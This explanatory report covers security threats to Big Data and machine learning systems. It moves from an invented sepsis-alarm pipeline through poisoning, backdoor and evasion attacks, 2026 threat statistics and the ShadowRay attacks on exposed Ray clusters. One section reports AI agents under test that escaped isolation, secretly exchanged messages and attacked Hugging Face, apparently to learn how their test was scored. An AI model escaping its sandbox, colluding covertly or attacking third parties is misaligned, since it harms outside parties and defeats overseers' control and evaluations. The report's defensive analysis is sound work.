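# The cyber threat situation and the security of Big Data and machine learning software

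## Parts of a Big Data and machine learning system, and what attackers want from it

A Big Data system stores and processes data that are too large, too fast or too varied for one machine, so it spreads the work over many. In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. The result is a model, which consists of numbers and the code that applies them to new cases. Hospitals, carmakers and grid operators run the two together. The Big Data system gathers the examples, and people or machines act on the model's predictions.

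Attackers can steal records from a Big Data and machine learning system or hold its machines to ransom, as they can with any large computer network. They can also manipulate the system's predictions to change what a doctor or a car relying on them does next.

### The pipeline, from the bedside to the alarm

The pipeline is the chain of steps from collecting data to using the model. *Landseer* (2026) divides it into four stages (data processing, training, testing and deployment), while Chen and Babar (2023), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, count five, starting with defining the problem and ending with maintenance. To illustrate the parts, suppose that a network of four hospitals wants early warning of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The network and all its figures are invented.

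The data come first from monitors at 800 beds, which record heart rhythm, blood pressure and breathing as continuous waveforms. The laboratories add test results, including lactate, a substance whose blood level often rises in severe sepsis. Each of the four sites has its own laboratory system, and units and names for the same test differ between them. The waveforms alone, at three per bed, 250 readings a second and two bytes a reading, come to about 100 gigabytes a day, or 38 terabytes a year.

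Several years of that would be hard for one machine to store and process, so the network runs a cluster, a group of computers that work as one. The storage software cuts each large file into blocks, puts the blocks on different machines and keeps spare copies in case a disk fails. A coordinating program divides each job, such as converting every lactate result to the same unit, into small tasks, sends each task to a machine that can reach the data it needs, and collects the results. The machines therefore have to accept jobs from one another over the network.

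The engineers build a table of examples from the cleaned records. Each row holds a few hours of one patient's readings and a label, 1 if a doctor later diagnosed sepsis and 0 if not. The engineers keep some rows back for testing and train the model on the rest. To save work, they install free software packages for the training and download a ready-made model that turns nurses' typed notes into numbers. The system's software supply chain is all the outside code, packages, tools, data and models that the engineers use to build it.

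Training produces a model file, which stores the numbers the training program found. Anyone who can replace this file can replace the model. A serving program loads the file, receives new readings from the wards every five minutes and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each patient. If the score passes 0.7, an alarm sounds on a nurse's phone.

The model's outputs also shape its later training data. After an alarm, the nurse calls a doctor, who orders blood tests and perhaps antibiotics. The tests, treatment and diagnosis go into the records that the network uses to retrain the model each month. A patient whom an early alarm saved from sepsis may even appear in the table as someone who never had it.

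### Basic terms of security

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. In the hospital network, it might be an administration page on the cluster that has no password, so a stranger could delete the night's readings. Most of the definitions in *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), are broader and also include weak procedures and internal controls. The broader definition is useful in a hospital because a caller can plant a false lactate value without touching a computer if laboratory staff accept corrected results by telephone without calling back to check.

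An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability. IEEE's reference page *Exploit* applies the word to code, data and sequences of commands. An attacker could exploit the open administration page with a ten-line script that finds the page and orders the cluster to erase its storage. The wards would then have no sepsis scores until someone restored a copy. A patch is changed code that removes the vulnerability or, under the definition in Brooklyn College's *Information Security*, reduces it. Patches can also do harm. If the engineers install one at midday and the serving program fails to restart, the wards will get no alarms that afternoon.

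A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number gives defenders in different places a common name for the same flaw. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, partner organisations around the world assign and publish the entries, with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability in the catalogue. The hospital's engineers can use the number to look for the affected version on their machines. An attacker can use the same record to look for hospitals that have not patched, and to pick the one whose alarms or archives are easiest to take down.

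A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can reach it. NIST's definition of *attack surface* lists three things an attacker may try at these points: entering the system, causing an effect on it, or extracting data from it. People overlook the second when a system relies on measurements. For example, a visitor who moves an electrode on a patient's chest changes the model's input, and may silence an alarm, without entering any computer.

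Security protects integrity, availability and confidentiality, as defined in NICCS's *Explore Terms*, a US government glossary. Integrity means that data are complete and have not been changed accidentally or without authorisation. If someone lowers the lactate values on their way from the laboratory, the score stays under 0.7 and the system raises no alarm for a patient with sepsis. Availability means that the system is accessible and usable on demand. An extortionist who encrypts the cluster cuts off the scores for 800 beds at once. Confidentiality means that information reaches only authorised people, programs and devices. Without it, a blackmailer might obtain a patient's HIV result. A leak may well be the worst of these failures in an office, but a loss of integrity or availability on a hospital ward can kill patients.

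### Written behaviour and learned behaviour

This vocabulary was developed for ordinary software and fits it better than it fits a model. For example, the programmer of the small program that converts lactate results from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre writes down the rule (divide by about 9), and a colleague can compare the code with a specification, the document that states what the program must do. When the output is wrong, either the code departs from the specification or the specification is mistaken, and either way someone can find the error and correct it.

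No such document exists for the sepsis model. The engineers choose a general formula $f_\theta$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters, and the training program searches for the values that make the average error over $n$ examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

In this expression, $x_i$ is one row of readings, $y_i$ is its label, and $L$ measures how far the score is from the label. The code contains the formula and the search, but not the rule for when to raise an alarm, which is learned from the examples.

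An attacker who changes some of the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ therefore gets a different $\hat{\theta}$ from the same code. An attacker can also leave $\hat{\theta}$ unchanged and get a different score by altering only a new patient's readings. A reviewer who checked every line of the training and serving programs and found no flaws would not have ruled out either attack. Chen and Babar make the same point from the engineer's side, drawing on an observation in earlier work on software quality that control passes from source code to data.

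The difference is one of degree, since few real programs have a complete specification, even fewer have a proof that they meet it, and engineers can at least test a model on data they held back from training. But that test measures average performance on patients similar to those in the training data, while an attacker can search for unusual cases where the model fails.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's reference work on attacks on machine learning, points out that the widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work. It compares machine learning with cryptography, though most ciphers in daily use also rest on unproven assumptions about which computations are hard. Cryptographers can at least state those assumptions more precisely than anyone can specify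 which readings should count as sepsis.

According to Chen and Babar, the first vulnerability note about a CVE in a commercial system based on machine learning appeared in 2020, about twenty years after CVE, the public catalogue of flaws, began.

### The NIST classification of attacks

Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive systems, such as the sepsis model, which return a label or a number, from generative systems, which produce text, images or other content. Within each group, they sort attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, knowledge and required access.

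Attacks at the training stage are forms of poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the data, labels, parameters or code. Once the model is in use, the attacker can alter its inputs, which Vassilev and colleagues call evasion, or extract information from its answers.

Attackers' goals for predictive systems follow the three properties of security, with somewhat different meanings. An integrity violation makes the model produce the predictions the attacker wants. An availability breakdown can leave the system running but make its output useless. For example, if a poisoned sepsis model raised the alarm for every second patient, nurses would ignore it within a week. An attacker who can only send inputs can also choose ones that require unusual amounts of computation and delay everyone else's scores.

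Vassilev and colleagues call the third goal "privacy", while the rest of the security field calls it "confidentiality". They use the term for both the theft of a model and leaks of its training data through its answers. In one such leak, membership inference, an attacker who already has a person's readings submits them to the model and judges from the score whether that person was among the training examples. In the hospital network, being among them would mean that the person had been a patient there. Generative systems add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around developers' restrictions on the output.

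The classification lists six capabilities that an attacker might have. In this list, "testing data" means any input to the finished model, whether on the ward or in a test.

| Capability | In the hospital network | Attacks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Adding or changing records before the monthly retraining | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
| Model control | Changing the parameters in the model file | Model poisoning |
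| Testing data control | Changing a patient's readings on the ward | Evasion, and setting off a backdoor |
| Label limit | Changing the readings in a training record, with no power over the diagnosis | Clean-label poisoning |
| Source code control | Tampering with the training program or a package it uses | Poisoning, including backdoors |
| Query access | Sending readings to the model and receiving scores | Black-box evasion, delay through costly inputs, many privacy attacks |

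Label limit, unlike the other entries, restricts the attacker. It matters because in many systems the labels come from someone the attacker cannot influence, here the diagnosing doctor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs, though an attacker who controls the source code can also plant a backdoor.

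Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its internals, as would a former engineer who left with the model file and the training table. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, like a clinic with an account on the scoring service. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and may know the design from a published article but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and justify studying white-box attacks as a test against the worst case.

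However, the hospital should not rely on attackers not knowing how the model works. An attacker can build a working imitation of the model by sending it many queries, a form of model extraction, and then study the imitation with full knowledge of its internals. *SecMLOps* (2026), a framework for adding security to every stage of the pipeline, identifies this risk as early as validation, when the model is answering test queries and is not yet in use on a ward.

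### Where the attacks meet the pipeline

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave attacks on the platform beneath the model to traditional cybersecurity, but the hospital has to defend both the model and the platform. Chen and Babar try to cover both, dividing attacks into data-, model- and system-oriented ones. Of the 52 papers on threats that they collected, however, 30 concerned models, 15 data and only 7 the system. These counts reflect the interests of researchers rather than those of attackers, and an attacker who wants a ransom may never need to know that the cluster holds a model.

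Most attacks fall into three families. In the first, attackers exploit software vulnerabilities, which can occur anywhere in the pipeline because every part of it runs code, including the monitors, the cluster, the packages and the program that opens the model file. In the second, data poisoning, attackers alter or add training data somewhere between the bedside and the finished training table so that the trained model behaves as they want. In the third, attackers send manipulated inputs to the serving program after training. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, often only slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output.

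Attacks from different families also combine. An intruder who gets into the cluster through an unpatched package can rewrite diagnoses in the stored records, and the next retraining then uses the false diagnoses. Readings that someone altered on the ward to silence one alarm stay in the records, so retraining can use them as well.

Vassilev and colleagues describe that route in industrial plants. Engineers there often retrain attack detectors on data from the running plant, because its normal signals drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can make the detector treat them as normal, so that a real attack later goes unnoticed. The hospital cannot avoid this problem by not retraining, because its patients, monitors and laboratory methods change too, and a model fitted to three-year-old data would slowly lose accuracy even without an attack.

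## The cyber threat situation in 2026

The hospital network's engineers cannot defend every part of the pipeline equally well, so they need to know roughly which attacks are most common and how long they have to fix a flaw once it becomes known. Government agencies publish yearly figures on both, mostly for attacks on ordinary software.

### The German and European reports

In November 2026 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) raised its rating of the country's IT security situation from "tense" to "tense to critical". BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026) attributes the change to developments in AI and a rise in exploitation attacks, in which attackers use a vulnerability in a system rather than, for example, tricking an employee. The main figures cover July 2025 to June 2026. Presse Augsburg's *BSI-Bericht* gives the daily count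 of vulnerabilities and the times to exploit.

| Measure | Change on the previous period | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Index | Up 50%, to an average of 170 | Three combined scores, with 2024 as 100 |
| Attack surfaces | Up 117% | A score, not a number of devices |
| Exploitation attacks | Up 48% | Attacks on the BSI's decoy machines |
| Scans for open services | Up 57% | Probes of decoy machines |
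| New vulnerabilities | Up 35%, to 160 a day | Flaws that became known |
| Time to exploit | From 53 to 25 days, and 8 in the second quarter of 2026 | Average time until the first known attack |

*BSI-Lagebericht 2026* (2026), a Grams IT blog post that goes through the full report, traces the 48% to honeypots, which are decoy computers with no real users. Almost anyone who contacts a honeypot is looking for something to attack. The figure therefore describes attempts, and one criminal with a faster scanning program can raise it without breaking into anything.

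New malware variants sent by e-mail fell by 20% in the same period, which the BSI interprets as a shift towards systems directly reachable from the internet. According to krone.at's *IT-Sicherheitslage ist „angespannt bis kritisch“*, criminal complaints about ransomware rose by 10%. Distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a service with requests until real users cannot reach it, rose by 34%.

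*Threat Landscape 2026*, published by the European Union's cybersecurity agency (ENISA, 2026), covers 2025. DDoS attacks made up 51.3% of the activity ENISA recorded and unauthorised access 39.5%. The motive was ideology in 57.3% of cases, money in 29.3%, and espionage by state-linked groups in 5.9%. Public administration was the target in 31.8% of cases, far ahead of business services (8.5%), transport (8%), manufacturing (6.9%) and finance (5.6%).

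Other attacks are more frequent, but ENISA considers financially motivated attacks, particularly ransomware, to have the greatest short-term impact. Like the BSI, ENISA finds that attackers gain unauthorised access mainly by exploiting vulnerabilities, which account for 60.4% in its figures. ENISA also observed that criminals, state-linked groups and disinformation networks continued to build AI into their operations.

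### What the BSI index adds up

The Cyber Index combines scores for the attack surface, for attacks and for the damage they cause. According to BSI's *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026), an attack results when a threat, such as malware, meets an attack surface, such as a web server. The amount of damage depends on the victim's resilience, for example on whether its software is up to date.

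According to Grams IT, the attack score rose by 9% to an average of 123 and the damage score by 33% to 168. These values fit a plain average of the three scores almost exactly. If the index is such an average, the attack surface score must have averaged $3 \times 170 - 123 - 168 = 219$. Dividing each score by its growth then gives the values for the year before:

| Score | July 2024 to June 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 | Points added to the index |
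|---|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | 101 | 219 | 39 |
| Attacks | 113 | 123 | 3 |
| Damage | 126 | 168 | 14 |
| Index (average) | 113 | 170 | 57 |

The average for the earlier year works out to 113, and 170 is 50% higher, as the BSI states. By this calculation, about 70% of the rise comes from the attack surface and only 6% from attacks. BSI president Claudia Plattner said in dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Alltagsgeräte im Visier* that when the index rises, people are more vulnerable, suffer more attacks and incur more damage. All three increased, but by very different amounts.

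The BSI's 117% figure is the growth of a normalised score, although krone.at reports it as growth in the targets of attack. It does not show that twice as many servers are open to the internet.

The damage score also has a weakness. The BSI attributes a noticeable part of the index's rise to larger ransom payments in individual cases. According to krone.at, the average payment rose to about 1.9 million dollars, but victims paid in only 20% of cases and the total fell by 8%. Whether ransom damage rose or fell therefore depends on whether it is measured per paying victim or for the whole country.

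The index does not yet include resilience. Its attack surface score should still fall if organisations take exposed services off the internet, and its damage score should fall if more attacks fail. Grams IT therefore goes too far in concluding that the index can really only rise or stagnate because it cannot register better defences. Schulmann and Waidner (2026), in *Vom Lagebericht… …zur Handlungsgrundlage*, raise a more basic objection to threat reports. They argue that an organisation can control the state of its own IT but not its attackers, and they want a national picture of resilience to guide investment. The BSI has some data of this kind. According to krone.at, 90% of the small and medium-sized firms the BSI surveyed rated their security as good or very good, while firms that took part in a BSI risk check met 55% of the minimum requirements on average.

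### What counts of incidents and vulnerabilities leave out

An attack is more likely to enter the statistics if someone announces it. Hacktivists, who attack for political reasons, want publicity. A group that names thirty ministry websites in one post can add thirty incidents to an analyst's list even if most of the sites stayed up. Ransomware gangs publish victims' names on leak sites to pressure them, and they can exaggerate a theft or list an old one again. Spies don't announce their attacks, and a company that pays a ransom quickly may never appear on a leak site. ENISA's figures therefore probably overstate the share of attacks motivated by ideology and understate the share that are espionage, although nobody can say by how much.

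The agency's totals for different years are also hard to compare because the periods they cover overlap. ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups* reports that the previous edition analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. The new edition covers a year that includes half of that period.

Serious incidents can become rarer even as attackers become more active. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, handled nine significant incidents in 2025, down from 15 in 2024, according to its *Threat Landscape Report 2025*. It also saw attackers target 198 software products that the institutions use, 80% more than in 2024. Nine incidents are too few to show a trend, but seven of them began with an exploited vulnerability.

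Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026), which summarises a report by the security testing company Synack, gives 48,244 new published vulnerabilities (CVEs) for 2025, 20% more than in 2024. This count measures how many flaws people discovered and reported. Because a flaw usually sits in a program for months or years before anyone finds it, the count rises when more researchers, or researchers with better tools, search the same code. If developers then repair the flaws, software can become safer even as the count rises.

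Attackers exploit only a small share of published vulnerabilities. The security company VulnCheck found first evidence of exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, 15% more than in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. That is equivalent to less than 2% of the CVEs published in 2025, and some of the 884 were published in earlier years.

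Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026 Executive Brief* (2026) shows a sharper rise, with 146 exploited vulnerabilities among the newly published serious ones (a severity score of 7 to 10 out of 10), against 71 in 2024. The two results are compatible, since VulnCheck also includes old and less serious flaws. Together they suggest that attackers' interest in new, serious vulnerabilities grew much faster than exploitation as a whole. Both companies sell security products, but their counts can still be compared with the BSI's.

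### How to read the time to exploit

Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt, quoted in ZDFheute's *BSI sieht höhere Gefahr für Cyberangriffe wegen KI*, contrasted an average of 61 days in 2024 with 8 days in the second quarter of 2026. In Grams IT's description of the BSI's chart, 61 days is the value for the third quarter of 2024 alone, and the values then fall to 43, 32, 16 and 8 days. These four later values average about 25 days, the BSI's figure for the whole period, so they are probably the period's four quarters.

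Rapid7 measured the time between a vulnerability's publication and its entry in a list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. From 2024 to 2025, the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5 days and the median from 8.5 to 5.0 days. Such averages cover only exploited vulnerabilities, and a few slow cases can raise the mean considerably. Half of the vulnerabilities in the 2024 figures were listed within 8.5 days, so a hospital that used the two-month mean as its patching deadline would have been too late for most of them.

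VulnCheck's data also indicate that much of this speed is not new. The share of exploited vulnerabilities that attackers used on or before the day the CVE appeared rose from 23.6% to 28.96%, but the other time patterns stayed close to those of 2024. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck cautioned that some of these flaws had appeared in a public advisory before they received a CVE, so not all of them were zero-days (vulnerabilities that attackers use before a patch exists).

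The most recent value may also be too low for a purely statistical reason. Suppose that attackers exploit half of all the vulnerabilities they ever use after 4 days and the other half after 90. The true average is 47 days. If an agency takes vulnerabilities published in June and stops counting on 30 June, it sees only the fast half and reports 4 days. The slow half will turn up in September. In general, with $T$ for the time to exploit and $c$ for the days between publication and the count, the agency records

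$$E[T \mid T \le c] \le E[T],$$

and the gap is widest for the newest vulnerabilities. Its chart would slope downwards even if attackers had not changed at all.

This bias arises if the BSI assigns each vulnerability to the quarter of its publication, though it is smaller if the BSI kept counting until shortly before the report came out in November. It disappears if the BSI assigns vulnerabilities to the quarter of their first exploitation, because a flaw from 2023 that attackers first exploited in May 2026 is then counted with its full three-year delay. The fall from 61 to 43 days is more reliable evidence than the fall from 16 to 8, because attackers had at least nine months to exploit anything published in the third quarter of 2025. The drop to 8 days may well be real too, but estimating its size with confidence will take another year of data.

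According to Grams IT, someone published a sample exploit for React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, on 4 December 2025, and waves of attacks began within hours. The BSI therefore wants operators to immediately patch serious flaws in internet-facing systems and, if a patch comes late, to check whether an intruder has already got in.

### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

The BSI expects AI to shorten these times further. It describes AI agents that find vulnerabilities, write exploits for them and combine several flaws into a new route of attack. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps.

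The main effect is on costs. An attacker first pays a fixed cost $F$ to find a flaw and write a working exploit. Each of $N$ targets then costs a further amount $c$ and brings in $g$ with probability $p$. The attack pays if

$$N(pg - c) > F.$$

If each target brings in 50 euros on average after costs and the exploit takes 20,000 euros' worth of a specialist's time, the attacker needs more than 400 vulnerable targets to make a profit. If an AI agent writes the exploit for 500 euros, eleven are enough. These prices are invented, but they show why cheaper exploits matter most for uncommon software. Criminals once had little financial reason to write an exploit for a program that only a few dozen hospitals use to serve their models, so its obscurity gave it some protection. Cheaper exploits also make it worthwhile to target a flaw that attackers can use only for a few days, before most operators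 have patched it.

It is harder to establish how far AI has already caused the measured changes. The BSI's index rose most in the first half of 2026, from around 130 at the end of 2025 to 181 and then 238. The VulnCheck and Rapid7 figures end in December 2025, so VulnCheck's stable patterns are compatible with an AI effect in spring 2026. The timing of the rise fits such an effect, but the index mostly measures exposed systems and does not show who or what wrote the exploits. There is at least one official case of an attack using AI. Deutschlandfunk's *Nutzung von Künstlicher Intelligenz verschärft Gefahr durch Cyberangriffe* (2026) reported that, on the day of the BSI's report, the European Commission confirmed that attackers had used AI in a cyberattack against it.

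Defenders can use the same abilities. Developers can have an agent search a program before its release and draft patches, which lets them repair flaws that no attacker has seen. A specialist at Germany's federal cyber agency, cited in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Experte*, says that attackers will keep their present advantage for a while, but that AI should later help to reduce it.

Repairing a flaw in the code does not protect anyone who still runs the old version. Help Net Security reports that Synack's customers cut their average repair time from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025. This figure cannot be compared directly with the BSI's 8 days, because these organisations pay for security testing and the average includes many flaws that nobody attacks. Hospitals and factories often take even longer, because they have to test a patch before using it near patients or machines.

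Many organisations are years behind on patching, so a few days' difference in how quickly new flaws are exploited matters little to them. *IT der Bundesministerien 2025* (Schulmann, 2026) examined the internet-visible systems of German federal ministries. Of more than 2,182 active critical CVEs, 1,050 (48%) dated from 2015 to 2017, and Schulmann names old, unpatched vulnerabilities as the main problem, ahead of zero-days. Attackers do not need AI to use an exploit that has been public for a decade. However, external scans commonly infer a flaw from a program's version number, which can be wrong when an operator has repaired the old version.

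### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to the dpa-AFX report, AI agents escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and attacked third parties. The largest such case hit Hugging Face, whose website distributes ready-made models and training data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found that its own agents had probably been responsible, as it explained in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

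OpenAI had been testing the agents' skill at cyberattacks. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

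OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September, US senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026).

This attack doesn't fit any of ENISA's three motives well, because nobody was after money, influence or state secrets. It also removes one doubt about the BSI's forecast of autonomous attacks, since hundreds of agents worked together against a real company without a person directing them to. It is weaker evidence about what criminals can do, because OpenAI had its own most capable models and a very large supply of computing power, and a ransomware gang may have neither.

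Attackers' choice of victim matters to anyone who downloads models. The hospital network downloaded its model for nurses' notes from an outside source, and an intruder who replaced such a file at the source could change the software of many hospitals at once.

### Which trends reach data platforms and model software

The growth in scanning and the short times to exploit apply to any cluster with services open to the internet, whatever data it stores, and to the packages around a model. Of VulnCheck's 884 exploited vulnerabilities, 129 were in open-source software, from which engineers build most data platforms and training programs. The largest group, 191, was in firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network, which an intruder would often have to get past to reach a cluster. Developer tools were among the products in which attackers most often used vulnerabilities more than four years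 old, so keeping an old version of a tool because a training program depends on it carries a measurable risk.

Most of the DDoS attacks in ENISA's figures matter less for a data platform, because hacktivists aim them at public websites. A scoring service that only the hospital's own wards can reach would keep running, while the same service in a public cloud would be more exposed. The 75,400 infected systems that the BSI reports to internet providers on an average day are also a minor concern, since 88% of them are Android devices, mostly consumer electronics such as television boxes, and they mainly supply the traffic for DDoS attacks.

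Attacks on the learned part of the system hardly show up in any of these measures. Someone who alters lactate results before the monthly retraining, or moves an electrode to silence an alarm, produces no new CVE and contacts no honeypot. The 50% rise in the index is therefore no evidence of whether data poisoning or adversarial examples became more common. The rise is relevant to these attacks only where an intruder needs a software vulnerability to reach the training records. In that case the hospital has the same few days to install the patch as it would against ransomware, but a changed diagnosis, unlike an encrypted disk, may go unnoticed for months.

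## Storage and computing clusters

The cluster is designed to run programs that people send it over the network. If it doesn't require a login, anyone who can connect can send one, so an intruder may be able to rewrite diagnoses in the hospital network's records without exploiting an unpatched flaw.

### How a cluster runs a job

Suppose that an engineer wants to convert five years of lactate results to one unit. On most clusters the job goes through roughly these steps:

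1. The engineer's computer sends the program to a coordinator, the machine that keeps track of all the others, and asks for a certain number of processors.
2. The coordinator looks up where the blocks of the lactate files are stored and divides the job into tasks, for example one per block.
3. It sends each task to a worker machine, along with the code. In Python, the sender often packs a function into a string of bytes, which the worker turns back into a live function (deserialisation).
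4. The worker reads its block from shared storage, runs the code on it and writes the result back.
5. Workers exchange intermediate results where a task needs them, such as all the values for one patient. If a worker fails, the coordinator gives its task to another.

Four open-source programs are common in such systems. Hadoop stores the blocks and, where possible, runs each task on a machine that already holds the data. Spark keeps intermediate results in memory where it can, which makes repeated calculations faster. Ray distributes ordinary Python functions, and engineers use it mainly to train and run models. Kafka stores and forwards streams of messages, such as readings from the monitors, while the programs that connect to it do the computing. An intruder who can submit jobs to Hadoop, Spark or Ray can run code. Access to Kafka typically allows an intruder to read or insert readings.

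The worker cannot check whether the code in step 3 serves a good purpose. According to the *Security* page of Ray's documentation, Ray does not distinguish between a tuning experiment and the installation of a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence). Someone who can reach the relevant network ports can run code by submitting a job, calling the interface behind the dashboard (the web page for monitoring the cluster), or sending a packed Python object.

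In step 4, the code also runs with the access rights the cluster has given its workers. If the workers can read every patient's record and overwrite the training table, so can a stranger's job. A missing login on a coordinator can expose the machines, the data and any passwords stored for other systems, whereas on an ordinary web page it may expose only that page. Hadoop, Spark and Kafka do not require authentication by default either. In its simple mode, for instance, Hadoop accepts whatever user name the sender claims.

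### The attacks on exposed Ray clusters

Attackers used Ray's job interface, which requires no login (CVE-2023-48022), in two known campaigns. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the first from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among its targets. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reports thousands of affected servers.

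Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a second campaign, which they discovered in November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers first sent many Ray servers a small job that would contact an address they were monitoring, so they could see which servers ran their code. They then submitted larger jobs and corrected the ones that failed by reading their error messages.

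To spread within a cluster, the attackers retrieved a list of all working machines from Ray and scheduled a task on each one. They did not have to break into each machine separately, because Ray's scheduler distributes code across the cluster. The tasks installed programs that mine cryptocurrency, disguised them as system services and downloaded new versions every 15 minutes. One payload used only 60% of the processors to avoid attention, although several clusters ran at 99%. On one machine, the miner occupied 23.9 gigabytes of graphics memory while Ray's dashboard showed no use of the graphics processor.

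Lumelsky and Elbaz infer from superfluous comments and explanatory text in the code that a language model wrote parts of it. That is plausible, but human programmers also leave odd comments, and the attack would have worked with hand-written code. Mining is one of the less harmful uses of such access. In the hospital, it would delay the sepsis scores, but an attacker who understood the tables could use the same job interface to change the scores.

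The number of exposed clusters is very uncertain. Lumelsky and Elbaz report more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Elsewhere they give a figure of more than 200,000 and describe a tenfold increase, which would imply a starting figure of about 20,000. Some of the servers are honeypots, and a reachable server has not necessarily been compromised.

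Geller reports in *The most vulnerable AI products* that the monitoring firm Censys detected 183,000 internet addresses with AI services of any kind in October 2025 and more than 294,000 in early 2026. The October figure is lower than Oligo's count for Ray alone a month later, so the two must define or detect servers differently. A study cited in *InferD* (2026), a paper on decoys for AI servers, found 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services, many without a login. Neither the Censys count nor this study shows how many computing clusters were open in 2026. The evidence supports the claim of thousands of victims fairly well, but support for the claim of hundreds of thousands of open clusters is much weaker.

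### The makers' position and the new login

Anyscale, which develops Ray, disputed that CVE-2023-48022 was a vulnerability. Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022* records the company's position that the report is irrelevant because, according to the documentation, Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. Ray is designed to run submitted code, and no patch could remove that function.

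Because the flaw was disputed, many security scanners left it out, as Oligo Security found, and engineers who did see it had no patched version to install. The race between patching and exploitation, which the BSI measures in days, therefore did not apply, and operators had to notice the open port and close it.

*InferD* gives a reason why so many servers were left exposed. The makers of AI software often assume a trusted network and leave each operator to provide one. Ollama, a program for running language models, accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but its documented setting for several users opens it to the whole network. An operator who follows such instructions and has no firewall exposes the server without making any other mistake. This explains the exposure better than carelessness does, because so many organisations made the same error. It also implies that changing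 the defaults will achieve more than issuing another warning.

Anyscale has added a login to open-source Ray. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, acknowledges that Ray had until then enforced no authentication for its dashboard and programming interfaces. When enabled, the login requires every machine and user to present a token, which is a secret text. Saglam called it "opt-out", but the first version left it off by default, and this insecure default received its own CVE number, according to Miggo's *CVE-2025-34351*.

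| Ray version | Change |
|---|---|
| 2.52.0 (November 2025) | Token login available, but off unless the operator turns it on |
| 2.55 | Access can follow the user roles of Kubernetes, a program that manages groups of machines |
| 2.59 | Login on by default for clusters that a program starts on its own machine |
| 2.61 | Login on by default for every cluster |

According to Ray's documentation in mid-November 2026, operators of remote clusters still had to turn on the login by hand, and it was due to become the general default in version 2.61. Clusters that stay on an older version will not get the new default. Some that upgrade may be interrupted, because a worker without the right token cannot join. A hospital would have to copy the token to all its machines before upgrading or risk losing its scores while it upgrades.

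The token is a fairly weak secret. Ray's documentation for developers explains that it does not expire, that each machine stores it as readable text, and that it also crosses the network as readable text unless the operator adds encryption. All machines and users share it. If there are $n$ copies and each leaks in a given year with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one leak is

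$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a secret is stored on 40 machines and 20 engineers' laptops, and each copy independently has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one copy leaks that year is about 45%. This is a rough illustration because the figures are invented and leaks may not be independent, but a secret with sixty copies clearly needs replacing from time to time.

A closed network may not be enough either, because of a second flaw in Ray. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains how a malicious web page could reach a copy of Ray on a developer's own laptop. Ray rejected requests that identified themselves as coming from a browser, but in Firefox and Safari a script can change this identification. Browsers also restrict how a page from one domain communicates with another. The attacker got around this restriction with DNS rebinding, which points the page's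 domain name first to a server on the internet and then to the developer's own machine. The developer only had to open the page for the attacker's commands to run on the laptop.

Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw on 26 November 2025. Almost nine months later, on 17 August 2026, CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies three days to act. The same version of Ray also introduced token login, which adds a second layer of protection if the operator turns it on, because a malicious page that still reached Ray could neither read nor guess the token.

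### Stolen passwords and hostile data files

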